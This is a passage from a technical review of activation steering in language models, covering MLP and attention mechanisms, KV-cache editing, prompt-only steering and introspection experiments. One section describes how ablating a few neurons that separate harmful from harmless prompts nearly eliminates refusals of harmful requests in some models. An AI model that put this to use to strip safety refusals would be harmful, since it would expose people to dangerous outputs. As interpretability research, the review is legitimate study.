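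The final MLP appears to affect more than the opening word. Adding the Qwen vector after attention made the model more likely to write words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". It also raised the probability of line breaks and of the symbols that begin Python comments. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the shift toward process words may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

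#### Early vectors do not turn into later ones

Sinii and colleagues tested whether an early vector turns into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the model, which could explain why vectors at many layers improve accuracy by similar amounts. They compared the change that a vector causes at each later layer with the vector they had trained for that layer. In Qwen, the change from the layer 14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the layer 15 vector, 0.23 with the layer 17 vector and 0.11 with the layer 20 vector. In Llama, the similarity had already fallen to 0.29 one layer later.

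Different directions can produce the same behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues tested this by training further vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones. These vectors performed worse than the originals, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. The researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

The experiment does not show how much of this drift comes from gated neurons rather than from normalization or attention.

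### Why the middle layers may work differently

Cheng and colleagues object to the work on the last two layers because researchers usually steer in the middle of a model, where the vector still has to pass through many blocks. Their own refusal vectors worked best at layers 12 to 20, depending on the model.

The last block is a special case because its MLP writes straight to the output. A middle-layer neuron that barely affects the next word directly may still matter through later components that read its output.

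In the middle layers, a skip-attention vector bypasses only the heads of the layer where it is added. If a researcher adds the vector $s$ after the attention of layer 16, every head in layer 17 still reads it. Bypassing attention altogether would require removing $s$ from the attention inputs of all later layers. In the refusal experiments, removing $s$ from the value inputs alone weakened steering considerably, so we cannot assume that vectors added in the middle layers bypass attention.

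The direct output path probably also matters less for vectors added at middle layers. A last-layer vector must point towards particular words to have any effect, whereas some of the refusal vectors look like noise when projected onto the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the final change caused by the last-layer vector had little in common with the changes caused by vectors at other layers, which themselves formed two clusters, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26.

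Results can differ even between neighbouring layers. Qwen's vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% sampled accuracy, while the vector at layer 25 reached 38.2%. Sinii and colleagues traced the gap to the normalization at the start of layer 25. A vector they trained just after that step recovered most of the lost accuracy, so normalization, which the algebra above leaves out, can block much of a vector's effect.

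Nobody has traced how the vectors at layers 9 and 16 in the table work, although they are more accurate than those at the last two layers. Sinii and colleagues leave the mechanism of middle-layer vectors to future work.

### Which neurons respond

There is little evidence on individual neurons. Cheng and colleagues treat each MLP layer as one component, and Sinii and colleagues test the final MLP as a whole. No experiment covered here identifies the neurons that respond to a behavioural steering vector, such as one for refusal, and shows that the steering depends on them.

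A neuron writes along the added direction $s$ if its output direction is close to $s$, and it reads $s$ if $s$ shifts its gate or input value. Steering along one neuron's output direction is the same as raising that neuron's activation by a fixed amount at every token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 0.5B, where a steering strength of 0.12 along one such direction equalled an activation increase of 37.4. That increase was about 140 times the neuron's average activation of 0.27 on texts about philosophy.

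$\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_I$ give a quick first list of the neurons that read the added direction, since computing them requires only the weights. The list might depend on very few of the vector's entries. Cheng and colleagues set all but 9 of the 3,072 entries of Llama 3.2 3B's refusal vector to zero, and its success on one set of harmful requests fell by only about 5%. With such a vector, only nine weights in each reading direction determine the shift. A neuron with a large shift may still not respond, because its gate may remain closed.

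#### Neurons that separate harmful from harmless requests

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, looked for neurons involved in refusal, but didn't use a steering vector to find them. They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, averaged the activations for each set, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest difference between the two averages. They dropped neurons that were among the most active on nearly every kind of prompt. They tested the remaining neurons by multiplying each one's activation by a number, where 0 switches the neuron off.

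Switching off these neurons reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 84% to 47% in Llama 3.2 3B. Refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight chat models. The same procedure found neurons in late layers of the base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants. Changing those neurons altered the content of the text but didn't make the models refuse.

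The baselines in this study are hard to reconcile. Without intervention, Llama 3.2 1B refuses 43.4% of 100 harmful requests in one table and 90% of the same requests in another. Herring and colleagues attribute the gap to using a smaller set of prompts to find the neurons, but that set does not affect the unmodified model's refusal rate.

The study also claims, without testing it directly, that the refusal direction breaks down into these few neurons. The neurons respond to harmful prompts, so a vector that approximates the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may well activate them too. To check, a researcher could add the refusal vector to harmless prompts, see whether these neurons become more active, and then test whether the model still refuses when they are held at their unsteered values.

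Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a summary from the company where the three researchers work, reports that increasing the activity of the selected neurons still damages the text, but switching them off does not. The reason is unknown. Adding a steering vector is closer to increasing their activity. The company's published sample of 200 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B spans layers 11 to 31, although the study found these neurons mainly in the last tenth of a model's layers.

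#### Features that respond to an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looks most closely at how MLPs respond to an added vector. The study added vectors for concepts such as "bread" at layer 37 of the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported an injected thought in 39.0% of trials with a vector and in none without.

Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its unsteered average reduced detection to 24.2%, the largest drop from any single layer. Copying this MLP's steered output into an unsteered run noticeably raised detection, which no other component's output did. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

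The researchers studied the MLPs using transcoders, separately trained substitutes for MLP layers that split the computation into features, each meant to respond to one recognisable pattern. They found two notable kinds of feature. Evidence carriers become more active as the vector gets stronger, each for particular directions. They number in the hundreds of thousands and are most common in layer 38, directly after the injection. Gate features are in layers 45 to 61 and make the model more likely to answer "No". They are most active without steering and become less active whether the researchers add or subtract a vector.

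Two simple carriers can produce that pattern. Suppose one outputs the steering strength when it is positive, the other outputs its absolute value when it is negative, and a gate feature's activation is 5 minus their combined output. At strengths of −4, 0 and 4, the gate feature's activation is then 1, 5 and 1.

Resetting the gate features to their unsteered values during steered runs made them push towards "No" again and cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered values into unsteered runs raised detection to 25.1% at most. Individual carriers mattered much less. Resetting the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly, but resetting all the carriers that feed the main gate feature roughly doubled its activity. The first neurons to respond to a vector may therefore be too numerous for a short list of them to explain the effect.

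These are transcoder features, and a real gated neuron might produce the same behavior differently. If its gate value is $4 + \alpha$ and its input value is $4 - \alpha$, its output is 0, 15.7 and 0 at strengths of −4, 0 and 4. One neuron's output can therefore drop to 0 in both directions without any carriers, which a single transcoder feature cannot do, according to the study.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object that transcoder features may not reflect the model's own computation, and that the earlier work used another language model to judge free-form replies. They gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma models ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector to one token or none, and read the answer from the logits of the first output token. Average accuracy at naming the right token ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing.

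Attention heads carried much of the signal here. Resetting 32 heads in the middle layers to their unsteered outputs made the models more likely to answer that nothing had changed. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which token the model named. Zou and colleagues searched only among attention heads, so their result does not rule out that MLP neurons also play a part. The task also requires some attention, because the vector is added at one token and the model answers at another, and MLPs cannot move information between tokens.

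## How a vector added to the prompt reaches later tokens

Because MLPs work on one token at a time, a vector added only to the prompt can affect a later token in two ways. Attention can carry its effect from the prompt tokens through the KV cache, or the steered model can generate a different token, which then becomes part of the input.

### From the prompt into the cache

A vector added to one prompt token changes that token's cached keys and values from the next layer upward. Every later token attends to these entries, which changes its own cached entries too. If the steered token is the last one in the prompt, the model also predicts the first word of the reply from it, so all four routes can influence that word. The model predicts later words from other tokens, which the vector affects only through the cached keys and values.

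A vector added only to the prompt is not added to the residual stream at generated tokens. It affects the neurons there only through what attention heads write into that stream, and it has no direct path to the logits at those positions.

The cache holds everything that earlier text contributes to later tokens. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) computed the cache for some passages in advance, loaded it, and asked the model questions about them. The answers were identical to those the model gave with the passages in its prompt, for all 500 questions in Qwen3 8B and all 200 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is expected because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows this rule.

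### The steered share

For a later, unsteered token $i$, the steered share sums a head's attention weights over the set $S$ of steered prompt positions:

$$\rho_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

Only those positions carry $\alpha s$ in their values, so with unchanged attention weights the head's output gains

$$\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}\,\alpha s W_{OV} = \alpha\,\rho_i\, s W_{OV}$$

An attention head's steering contribution to a later token is the steering strength times the share of its attention on steered tokens times the value vector it computes from the steering vector (leaving out normalization). If the head gives 20% of its attention to the one steered token, this contribution is a fifth of what it would be if every token carried the vector. This is probably one reason models tolerate, and need, much stronger vectors when only a single prompt token is steered.

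The key shift changes this share, because it affects only the steered positions. It adds $\alpha\kappa_i$ to the score of each, where $\kappa_i = h_i W_{QK}\, s^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$ (leaving out position encoding). The share becomes

$$\rho'_i = \frac{\rho_i\, e^{\alpha\kappa_i}}{1 - \rho_i + \rho_i\, e^{\alpha\kappa_i}}$$

and the full change in the head's output is

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,h_j W_{OV} + \alpha\,\rho'_i\, s W_{OV}$$

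When every token carries $s$, the share is 1 and this becomes the earlier formula. The table starts from a share of 0.2 and shows how the key change affects the second term, in multiples of the steering value vector.

| Score change per unit of strength, $\kappa_i$ | Share at strength 1 | Added at strength 1 | Share at strength 5 | Added at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
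| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 4.87 |

In the first row, a stronger vector adds less because the head stops attending to the steered token. In the last row, the head attends almost entirely to that token. The query-key path therefore matters more here than in steering that covers every token, where the value term doesn't depend on the attention weights. The refusal experiments that froze attention weights steered every token, so their small losses don't show how much freezing would reduce the effect of prompt-only steering.

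Both $\rho_i$ and $\kappa_i$ depend on the reading token, so a single steered prompt token affects some later tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Ordinary instructions also affect later tokens unevenly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models reply under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then ran the same replies without it and subtracted the activations. In layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction changed the activations of some reply tokens a great deal and others very little, whereas a constant vector added at every token does not vary in this way.

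### Imitating an extra prompt token

Zhu and Zhu ask whether changing an existing token can have the same effect as adding an instruction token. For one head and one reading token, let $A_n$ and $A_p$ be the exponentials of the head's scores for the last input token $n$ and an added token $p$, before the softmax divides by the sum. To replace both tokens, the steered token needs a weight of $A_n + A_p$ and a value equal to the average of their values, weighted by $A_n$ and $A_p$.

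For example, let $A_n = 2$ and $A_p = 1$, and let the other tokens' weights sum to 5. Along one output direction, token $n$ has value 1, token $p$ has value 4 and the others have 0. With the added token, the head outputs $(2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4)/8 = 0.75$. Without it, the head gives the same output if token $n$ has weight 3 and value 2, since $3 \cdot 2/8 = 0.75$. The vector must therefore raise token $n$'s value by 1 and its score by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

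Their first theorem gives a vector that does both:

$$\alpha s = \frac{A_p}{A_n + A_p}\,(h_p - h_n) + \mu z$$

The first part moves the token towards $p$ and sets the value. The head's value matrix maps the direction $z$ to zero, but $z$ still changes the score, and $\mu$ is chosen to give the required score. The theorem requires such a direction to exist, which is a mild condition for one head because a value matrix reads only 64 or 128 dimensions out of several thousand.

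The other assumptions are much stronger. The reading token must have the same query in both cases, and the activations of all context tokens must stay fixed before the change. The proof also leaves out normalization and position encoding. In a real model, a change in layer 16 alters the queries in layer 17, so a match in one layer doesn't guarantee a match in the next. The same vector must also work for every head in the layer, but different heads may require different vectors. Finally, the formula contains $h_p$, so a researcher can't build the replacement without the instruction.

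#### How far the match extends

The vector depends on the reading token's query, but later tokens have different queries. Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds if the new query differs from the old one only in directions perpendicular to both the steering vector's contribution to the key and the difference between the keys of $p$ and $n$. In a head with 64-dimensional queries, the query can therefore vary in 62 or 63 dimensions. For other queries, the error is at most a constant times the query's distance from the set of queries where the match holds.

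The theorem extends to several prompt tokens and several steered tokens that share one vector, but each extra token can add a key direction that the query must not move along. With four prompt tokens and four steered ones, the theorem guarantees only 56 free dimensions for the same head.

Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in the language model OLMo 3 7B, using its actual attention computation, including normalization and position encoding. They fitted a vector to match a four-token prompt at one query and then moved the query. The error was very small inside the matching set and grew with distance from it. It also tended to grow with longer prompts and more steered tokens, so steering more positions with the same vector does not necessarily imitate an instruction better.

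Across the layers tested, a constructed vector fitted jointly to all heads was partly aligned with the usual difference-in-means vector for safety: their cosine similarity was positive.

### One position in place of several

The steered share also gives the exchange rate between strength and number of positions. If $\alpha s$ on the set $S$ adds $\alpha \rho_i\, sW_{OV}$, the same vector on a single position $k$ adds as much when its strength is

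$$\beta^* = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}}{a_{ik}}$$

If five steered positions have attention weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the steering strength is 1, together they add $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ times the steering value vector. Steering only the last position, which has a weight of 0.2, requires a strength of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ to add the same amount.

The match is exact only if the vector does not change the attention weights. Otherwise, the change in the key is also multiplied by 2.5. The table shows the effect when each unit of strength changes a steered token's attention score by 0.5.

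| Score change per unit of strength | Added by five positions at 1 | Added by the last position at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 0.62 | 1.16 |

Zhu and Zhu prove that the gap between the two outputs is at most proportional to the size of this score change. The strength needed at the last position also differs between heads and between reading tokens. If a token's attention across the five positions fell from 0.2 to 0.05 instead of rising, the last position would need a strength of 10.

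A test of the formula in OLMo 3 7B compared steering 128 positions at a strength of 0.1 with steering one position at various strengths. The predicted $\beta^*$ gave the lowest average error over 100 examples. If the reading token attended equally to all 128 positions, $\beta^*$ would be 12.8. The behavioural experiments instead used strengths chosen by their results, since perfectly imitating full steering might also reproduce its damage to other abilities.

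### How much behaviour a short prefix keeps

Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector to the last prompt token and, in longer versions, to the first few generated tokens. Only the one-token version is strictly prompt-only steering, since the five-token version also covers the first four tokens of the reply. Full steering starts at the same token and continues to the end of the reply.

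The experiments tested all three in Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, on five tasks. In three, the model had to refuse harmful requests, reply positively or reply politely. In the other two, it solved mathematics problems and had to give the answer on a final line, either in a box or in plain text. A judge model decided whether each reply showed the behaviour. To measure the effect of steering on other abilities, the experiments used accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for the first three tasks and mathematical accuracy for the two formatting tasks.

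For each setting, the researchers tried nine layers and four strengths, and chose the combination that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered ability score. Besides plain addition, they used COAST, which rotates an activation towards the steering direction without changing its length.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's ability. In OLMo 3 7B, a longer prefix gave modestly more control but reduced ability further. Full steering still gave better control in some settings. Written instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

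The formatting tasks provide the most information about how steering affects later tokens. The researchers built the vector from activations at the last prompt token, with and without the formatting instruction. They added it at the start of a reply of up to 4,096 tokens and checked only the final line. This brief steering still influenced that line after the model had worked through the problem. The effect could have reached the final line through altered cache entries or the model's own earlier words, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

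Zhu and Zhu also compared the short prefixes with strengths that fade gradually and with two methods that adjust the strength at each token. These methods gave more control in several settings but did not consistently improve both control and ability.

Two details limit the comparison. The study tested only four strengths, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length, so the best strength for full steering could easily lie between two of them. The safety vector points from harmful examples to benign ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues induced refusal by adding a vector that points from harmless requests to harmful ones. The kinds of examples used may explain the opposite direction, but the study does not discuss it.

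### Editing the cache directly

If prompt steering reaches later tokens through stored keys and values, a researcher can edit them directly in the cache instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) did this in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* to make small models reason step by step.

They ran a model on pairs of prompts with worked examples, one with the reasoning written out and one with only the answers. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the keys and values in every layer and averaged the differences, which gave a key vector $S^k_l$ and a value vector $S^v_l$ for each layer $l$. To steer, they process a new prompt as usual and then change one position in the cache, once:

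$$K_l \leftarrow K_l + c^k S^k_l, \qquad V_l \leftarrow V_l + c^v S^v_l$$

The cache holds entries only for tokens the model has already processed. The researchers therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, so that the position they edit is in the cache before the reply begins.

Editing the cached entry in layer 16 doesn't change the entry in layer 17, because the model never recomputes past tokens. Belitsky and colleagues conclude that cache steering avoids the build-up that makes ordinary steering unstable. This is true at the edited token, but at a generated token the heads in every layer still add the effects of the edits to the same residual stream, and later layers respond to the sum.

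The researchers tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.2 3B when it always takes the most probable token:

| Benchmark | No steering | "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | Residual-stream steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 74.3% | 77.1% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 68.5% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
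| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 70.3% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 69.4% | 76.9% | 72.3% | 73.3% |

Across all models and benchmarks, cache steering outperformed the unsteered baseline in 20 of 24 cases and residual-stream steering in 19. It was weakest on math word problems, where it did worse than residual-stream steering in three of six models, including Qwen2 0.5B (18.0% versus 23.8%). With random sampling, it also scored slightly below the unsteered baseline on these problems in five of the six models.

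The effect on behaviour was clearer than the effect on accuracy. Cache steering increased the average length of Llama 3.2 3B's replies from 160 tokens to 285, compared with 181 for the written instruction. In Llama 3.1 70B, it raised accuracy on a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the written instruction lowered it to 62.7%. Cache steering also added almost no running time, with generation taking about 10 milliseconds per token, against 15 for residual-stream steering.

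The method can also transfer a style of reasoning. In a test with 20 questions per style on a model with 360 million parameters, 90% to 95% of replies matched the intended form for numbered steps, causal chains and analogies. The rates for two less common styles were 35% and 15%.

#### Why keys are harder to edit than values

Belitsky and colleagues needed far smaller changes to the keys than to the values. On science questions in Llama 3.2 1B, the best strengths were about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values, and varying the key strength between 0 and 0.4 made little difference. The values therefore seem to produce most of this method's effect.

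Pustovit found that larger key edits can damage outputs. Adding differences between cached keys as well as values, at a strength of 1, left only 27% of outputs coherent. Rotary position encoding may explain this. It rotates keys before they are cached, so a difference between keys from different positions mixes mismatched rotations. It does not rotate values, and a vector added to the residual stream enters before the rotation, so neither kind of edit has this problem.

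Pustovit then left the keys unchanged and edited only the values. The vectors came from 30 pairs of code examples, each with one example that handled errors carefully and one that handled them sloppily. The test counted error-handling patterns in the outputs for 15 programming tasks, on a scale from 0 to 9, and checked how many outputs were valid code.

| Strength | Qwen3 8B, score | Qwen3 8B, valid code | Llama 3.1 8B, score | Llama 3.1 8B, valid code |
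|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100% | 2.47 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| Text in the prompt instead | 3.67 | | 3.80 | |

At its best strength, value editing achieved about 43% of the gain from text in both models. The test had only 15 tasks and was scored by pattern matching, so small differences in this table mean little, but the shortfall against text is large.

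Editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect in Qwen (1.93) and most of it in Llama (2.27). Editing only the last third gave 0.67 in Qwen and 1.47 in Llama, about the same as no edit, possibly because too few layers remain after that point to turn what the heads read into different words.

Value edits can also interfere with the model's use of other content in the cache. Pustovit gave Qwen3 8B facts through the cache while steering it towards formal language. Up to a strength of 0.7, the model's accuracy on questions was about the same as without steering (73.0% against 72.5%), and its formality score rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. At a strength of 2, formality reached 0.32, but accuracy fell to 40.5%.

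### Training a vector for the prompt

Prefix Steering uses ordinary difference-in-means vectors. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains vectors for the positions where they will be added. The vector is added to only a few prompt tokens, and training raises the probability of example replies that contain a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For every reply token after the first, the training signal can reach the vector only through the cached keys and values, so training favors directions that work through them.

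They train the strength together with the direction, from 72 examples per concept, so nobody has to search for a strength afterwards. Their analysis of training shows that if the learning rate for the strength is raised, the learning rate for the direction must be lowered proportionally.

The experiments used AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a concept into its reply to an unrelated instruction. A judge model gives 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor score lowers it sharply. The first experiment compared steering positions on ten concepts per model. Each cell gives the best overall score, with the best concept score in brackets.

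| Steered tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, prompt and reply | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Every prompt token | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| Last two prompt tokens | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.71 (0.94) | 1.11 (1.28) |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

Steering the whole prompt and none of the reply put more of the concept into replies than steering every token did, but the replies were worse overall. Steering four tokens gave the best balance in all three models, with prompts averaging only 13 to 21 tokens.

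Bao and colleagues then ran a larger test, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. They also measured the vectors' effect on math word problems, long prompts, and prompts that tell the model to avoid the concept. The long prompts were the same math problems preceded by five solved examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. The results below are for vectors trained to favour replies with the concept over replies without it.

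| Test | Steering | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, ordinary instructions | Every token | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Math accuracy | None | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| | Every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| | Four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Overall score, long prompts | Every token | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
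| | Four prompt tokens | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Overall score, prompts that forbid the concept | Every token | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

On ordinary instructions, steering only the prompt worked as well as or better than steering every token. On long prompts, it did worse in both Gemma models, where the concept score dropped to 0.36 and 0.61, compared with 1.42 and 1.35 for steering every token. A simple explanation is that the four steered tokens have to compete for attention with about a thousand others. Qwen lost much less of the concept and wrote better replies, so it did better overall.

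Steering only four prompt tokens also worked less well than steering every token when the prompt forbade the concept, in all three models. Steering every token adds the vector again at each step, whereas later tokens can attend to the written instruction as easily as to the four steered tokens. Steering the four tokens still did far better than a written instruction to include the concept, which scored 0.13 or less.

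Part of the gap in math accuracy comes from the strength of the vectors. When the researchers halved their strength on every token, math accuracy recovered to 28.4%, 59.1% and 77.6%, close to the prompt-only figure in Qwen. But the halved vectors scored only 0.05 to 0.17 on prompts that forbade the concept, losing the advantage they had there at full strength.

#### Different positions, different directions

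Vectors trained to be added to four prompt tokens and vectors trained to be added to every token had cosine similarities below 0.25, though never negative. The prompt-only vectors were also longer, with lengths between 10 and 40, while the others were mostly under 10. Bao and colleagues argue that a vector trained for every token cannot be reused on the prompt unchanged, because it works by a different mechanism and needs a new strength.

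This seems to conflict with Prefix Steering, where untrained vectors worked when added at one prompt token. But Zhu and Zhu chose a new strength for each prefix length, and they took the vectors from the last prompt token, where they later added them. The behaviours they steered, such as refusal and politeness, may also be easier to trigger than an arbitrary concept in an unrelated reply. Neither study tested trained and untrained vectors on the same task.

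Bao and colleagues also looked at attention maps in layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B, the first layer after the steering, for one concept and one question about baking a cake. With the prompt-only vector, the maps stayed close to the unsteered ones, and most heads attended more strongly from the end of the prompt to the words of the question. With the vector on every token, several heads attended very little to the question and mostly to the start-of-text token. This resembles the loss of focus that Luo and colleagues measured with query vectors. It may explain some of the lost mathematical ability, though one example is too few to tell how common the pattern is.

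## Whether altered activations or generated words carry the effect

After a researcher stops adding a vector, its effect can persist through the altered cache entries or through the words the steered model wrote. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, call the first route the hidden-state channel and the second the text channel.

In an ordinary steered reply, the effects of altered activations and generated words are mixed from the second token onward. Zhu and Zhu leave open which of them carried the effect of brief steering through to the last line of a long mathematical answer. Belitsky and colleagues edit the cache only once. At first this edit acts only through the altered activations, but once it has changed a few words, those words also affect the rest of the reply.

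### Rebuilding the cache from the same words

The two channels can be separated because software can compute a cache for any text, including text that a steered model wrote. The test has three steps:

1. Let the model write with steering on, and keep the resulting cache.
2. Run the finished text through the model again from the beginning without steering, which gives a second cache for the same words.
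3. Switch steering off, ask the same question after each cache, and compare the answers.

The words are identical, so any difference between the answers comes from the hidden states. The second cache never contained the vector, so steering can affect the answer generated from it only through the words.

Berg and Kaiser ask the model to choose between two options and measure the choice margin,

$$m(c) = \log p_S(c) - \log p_U(c)$$

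where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities, under cache $c$, of the option linked to steering and of the other option. If the margin is 5 with the original cache and 3 with the rebuilt one, the hidden-state channel adds 2.

This subtraction counts any joint effect of the two channels as part of the hidden-state effect. For example, if a gloomy cache affected the model only when the words were gloomy too, that effect would disappear when the cache was rebuilt, and the subtraction would assign all of it to the hidden-state channel. A second experiment, in which steering never changes the words, avoids this problem.

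### Two zones and a choice

Berg and Kaiser drew two meaningless labels for each conversation, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and picked one at random as the conditioned zone. The model "visited" each zone six times. On each visit, the prompt named the zone and asked for a few sentences about the model's experience there. They steered the model only while it read and answered prompts about the conditioned zone. They then asked the unsteered model which zone it would continue in.

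The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on short passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and on passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. It was added at the middle layer of seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A dose of 1 was the strongest setting at which a model still wrote coherent text. At that dose, the vector was 0.30 times as long as a typical activation in OLMo 2 32B and the three Qwen models, 0.15 times in Gemma 3 27B, 0.60 times in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.70 times in Mistral Small 24B. A dose of −1 subtracted the same vector.

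Steering changed the descriptions. In OLMo, a positive dose produced a description of a calm forest with birdsong, and a negative dose produced one of a silent place full of dread. When the researchers recomputed the cache without steering, the choice margin still rose with the dose, so the generated words alone could affect the choice. The margin rose more steeply with the original cache, and the difference in margin between the two caches also tended to grow with the dose.

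Rebuilding the cache with the opposite dose could reverse the preference. A zone with cheerful descriptions became the less preferred one when the model had processed those descriptions under negative steering.

### Steering only the cache

In the second experiment, the model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. The researchers then reprocessed the finished conversation, adding the vector only at the tokens of the conditioned zone's turns. The text was therefore the same at every dose, and only the cache differed.

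In one OLMo conversation, the unsteered model already favoured the conditioned zone, which it had described as warm and cosy, over one it had described as sterile. The margin was 1.78, or odds of about 6 to 1. With a dose of 1 in the cache, the margin rose to 3.53, or about 34 to 1. The model named the same zone both times, so counting its choices would have missed the change. Comparing two caches for the same conversation also removes the preference due to the descriptions from the measured effect.

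In OLMo, the margin rose steadily with the dose, by about as much as the hidden-state channel had added in the first experiment. Across all seven models, the two kinds of text gave similar estimates. The estimates differed detectably in three models, by 11% to 16% of the effect. The joint effect of gloomy words and a gloomy cache must therefore be small.

The hidden-state channel was robust in five of the seven models with fixed text (all but Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B) and in four when the models wrote under steering.

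#### Controls

Berg and Kaiser used random directions of the same length to test whether any large disturbance to a zone's cache entries might change how attractive the zone looks. They used eight directions in the first experiment and 24 in the second. In OLMo, the random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Vectors for indoor against outdoor, large against small and fast against slow also had smaller effects than the pleasantness vector in the five models with a robust effect. Some of these vectors moved the choice the same way at both signs, which suggests that models may slightly disfavour a steered zone whatever the direction.

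When the models were asked which zone to avoid, the effect changed sign in every model that had shown one with the original question. This is evidence against the explanation that a model names the conditioned zone simply because its altered entries attract attention, since it should then name that zone just as readily for either question. Averaging the two questions, with the second reversed, gave an effect larger than that of any of the 24 random directions in all seven models, though in Qwen3 32B this came entirely from the "avoid" question.

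The models could still retrieve the words from the altered cache. Five repeated their earlier descriptions about as accurately at high doses as at low ones, while Gemma and Mistral got worse. Steering also shifted the choice without any descriptions, when each visit consisted of only the zone's label and an empty reply. In every model except Gemma, its effect was larger than that of every random direction.

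More visits or a higher dose increased the effect. One visit at full strength generally had a larger effect than six visits at one-sixth strength, although the total was the same. The key shift and gated neurons could both explain this, since their effects can grow faster than the strength.

### Keys or values

A steered cache differs from an unsteered one in both its keys and its values. Berg and Kaiser separated the two effects by combining steered keys with unsteered values from the same text, and unsteered keys with steered values. Steered keys change how much heads attend to the conditioned zone, while steered values change what information the heads copy from it. Steered values can also shift attention indirectly, by changing the queries in later layers.

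This test covered three models, with one full-strength visit to the conditioned zone. Keys carried most of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, values did in Qwen3 14B, and both contributed in OLMo 2 32B.

The two shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose a head attends equally to one token from each zone. Before attention weighting, the conditioned zone's token adds 1 to that zone's margin and the other token subtracts 1, so the head's output is 0. If steering raises the first token's attention score by 1, its weight becomes 0.73 and the output is 0.46. If steering instead raises that token's value from 1 to 2, the output is 0.50. With both changes the output is 1.19, which is more than the 0.96 obtained by adding the separate effects.

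Keys play a larger role in Llama here than attention weights did in the refusal experiments, where every token carried the vector and most of the key shift cancelled. Here only the tokens in the conditioned zone carry it, so the shift can move attention towards or away from them. In direct cache editing, most of the effect also seemed to come from values, possibly because rotary encoding makes stored keys harder to edit.

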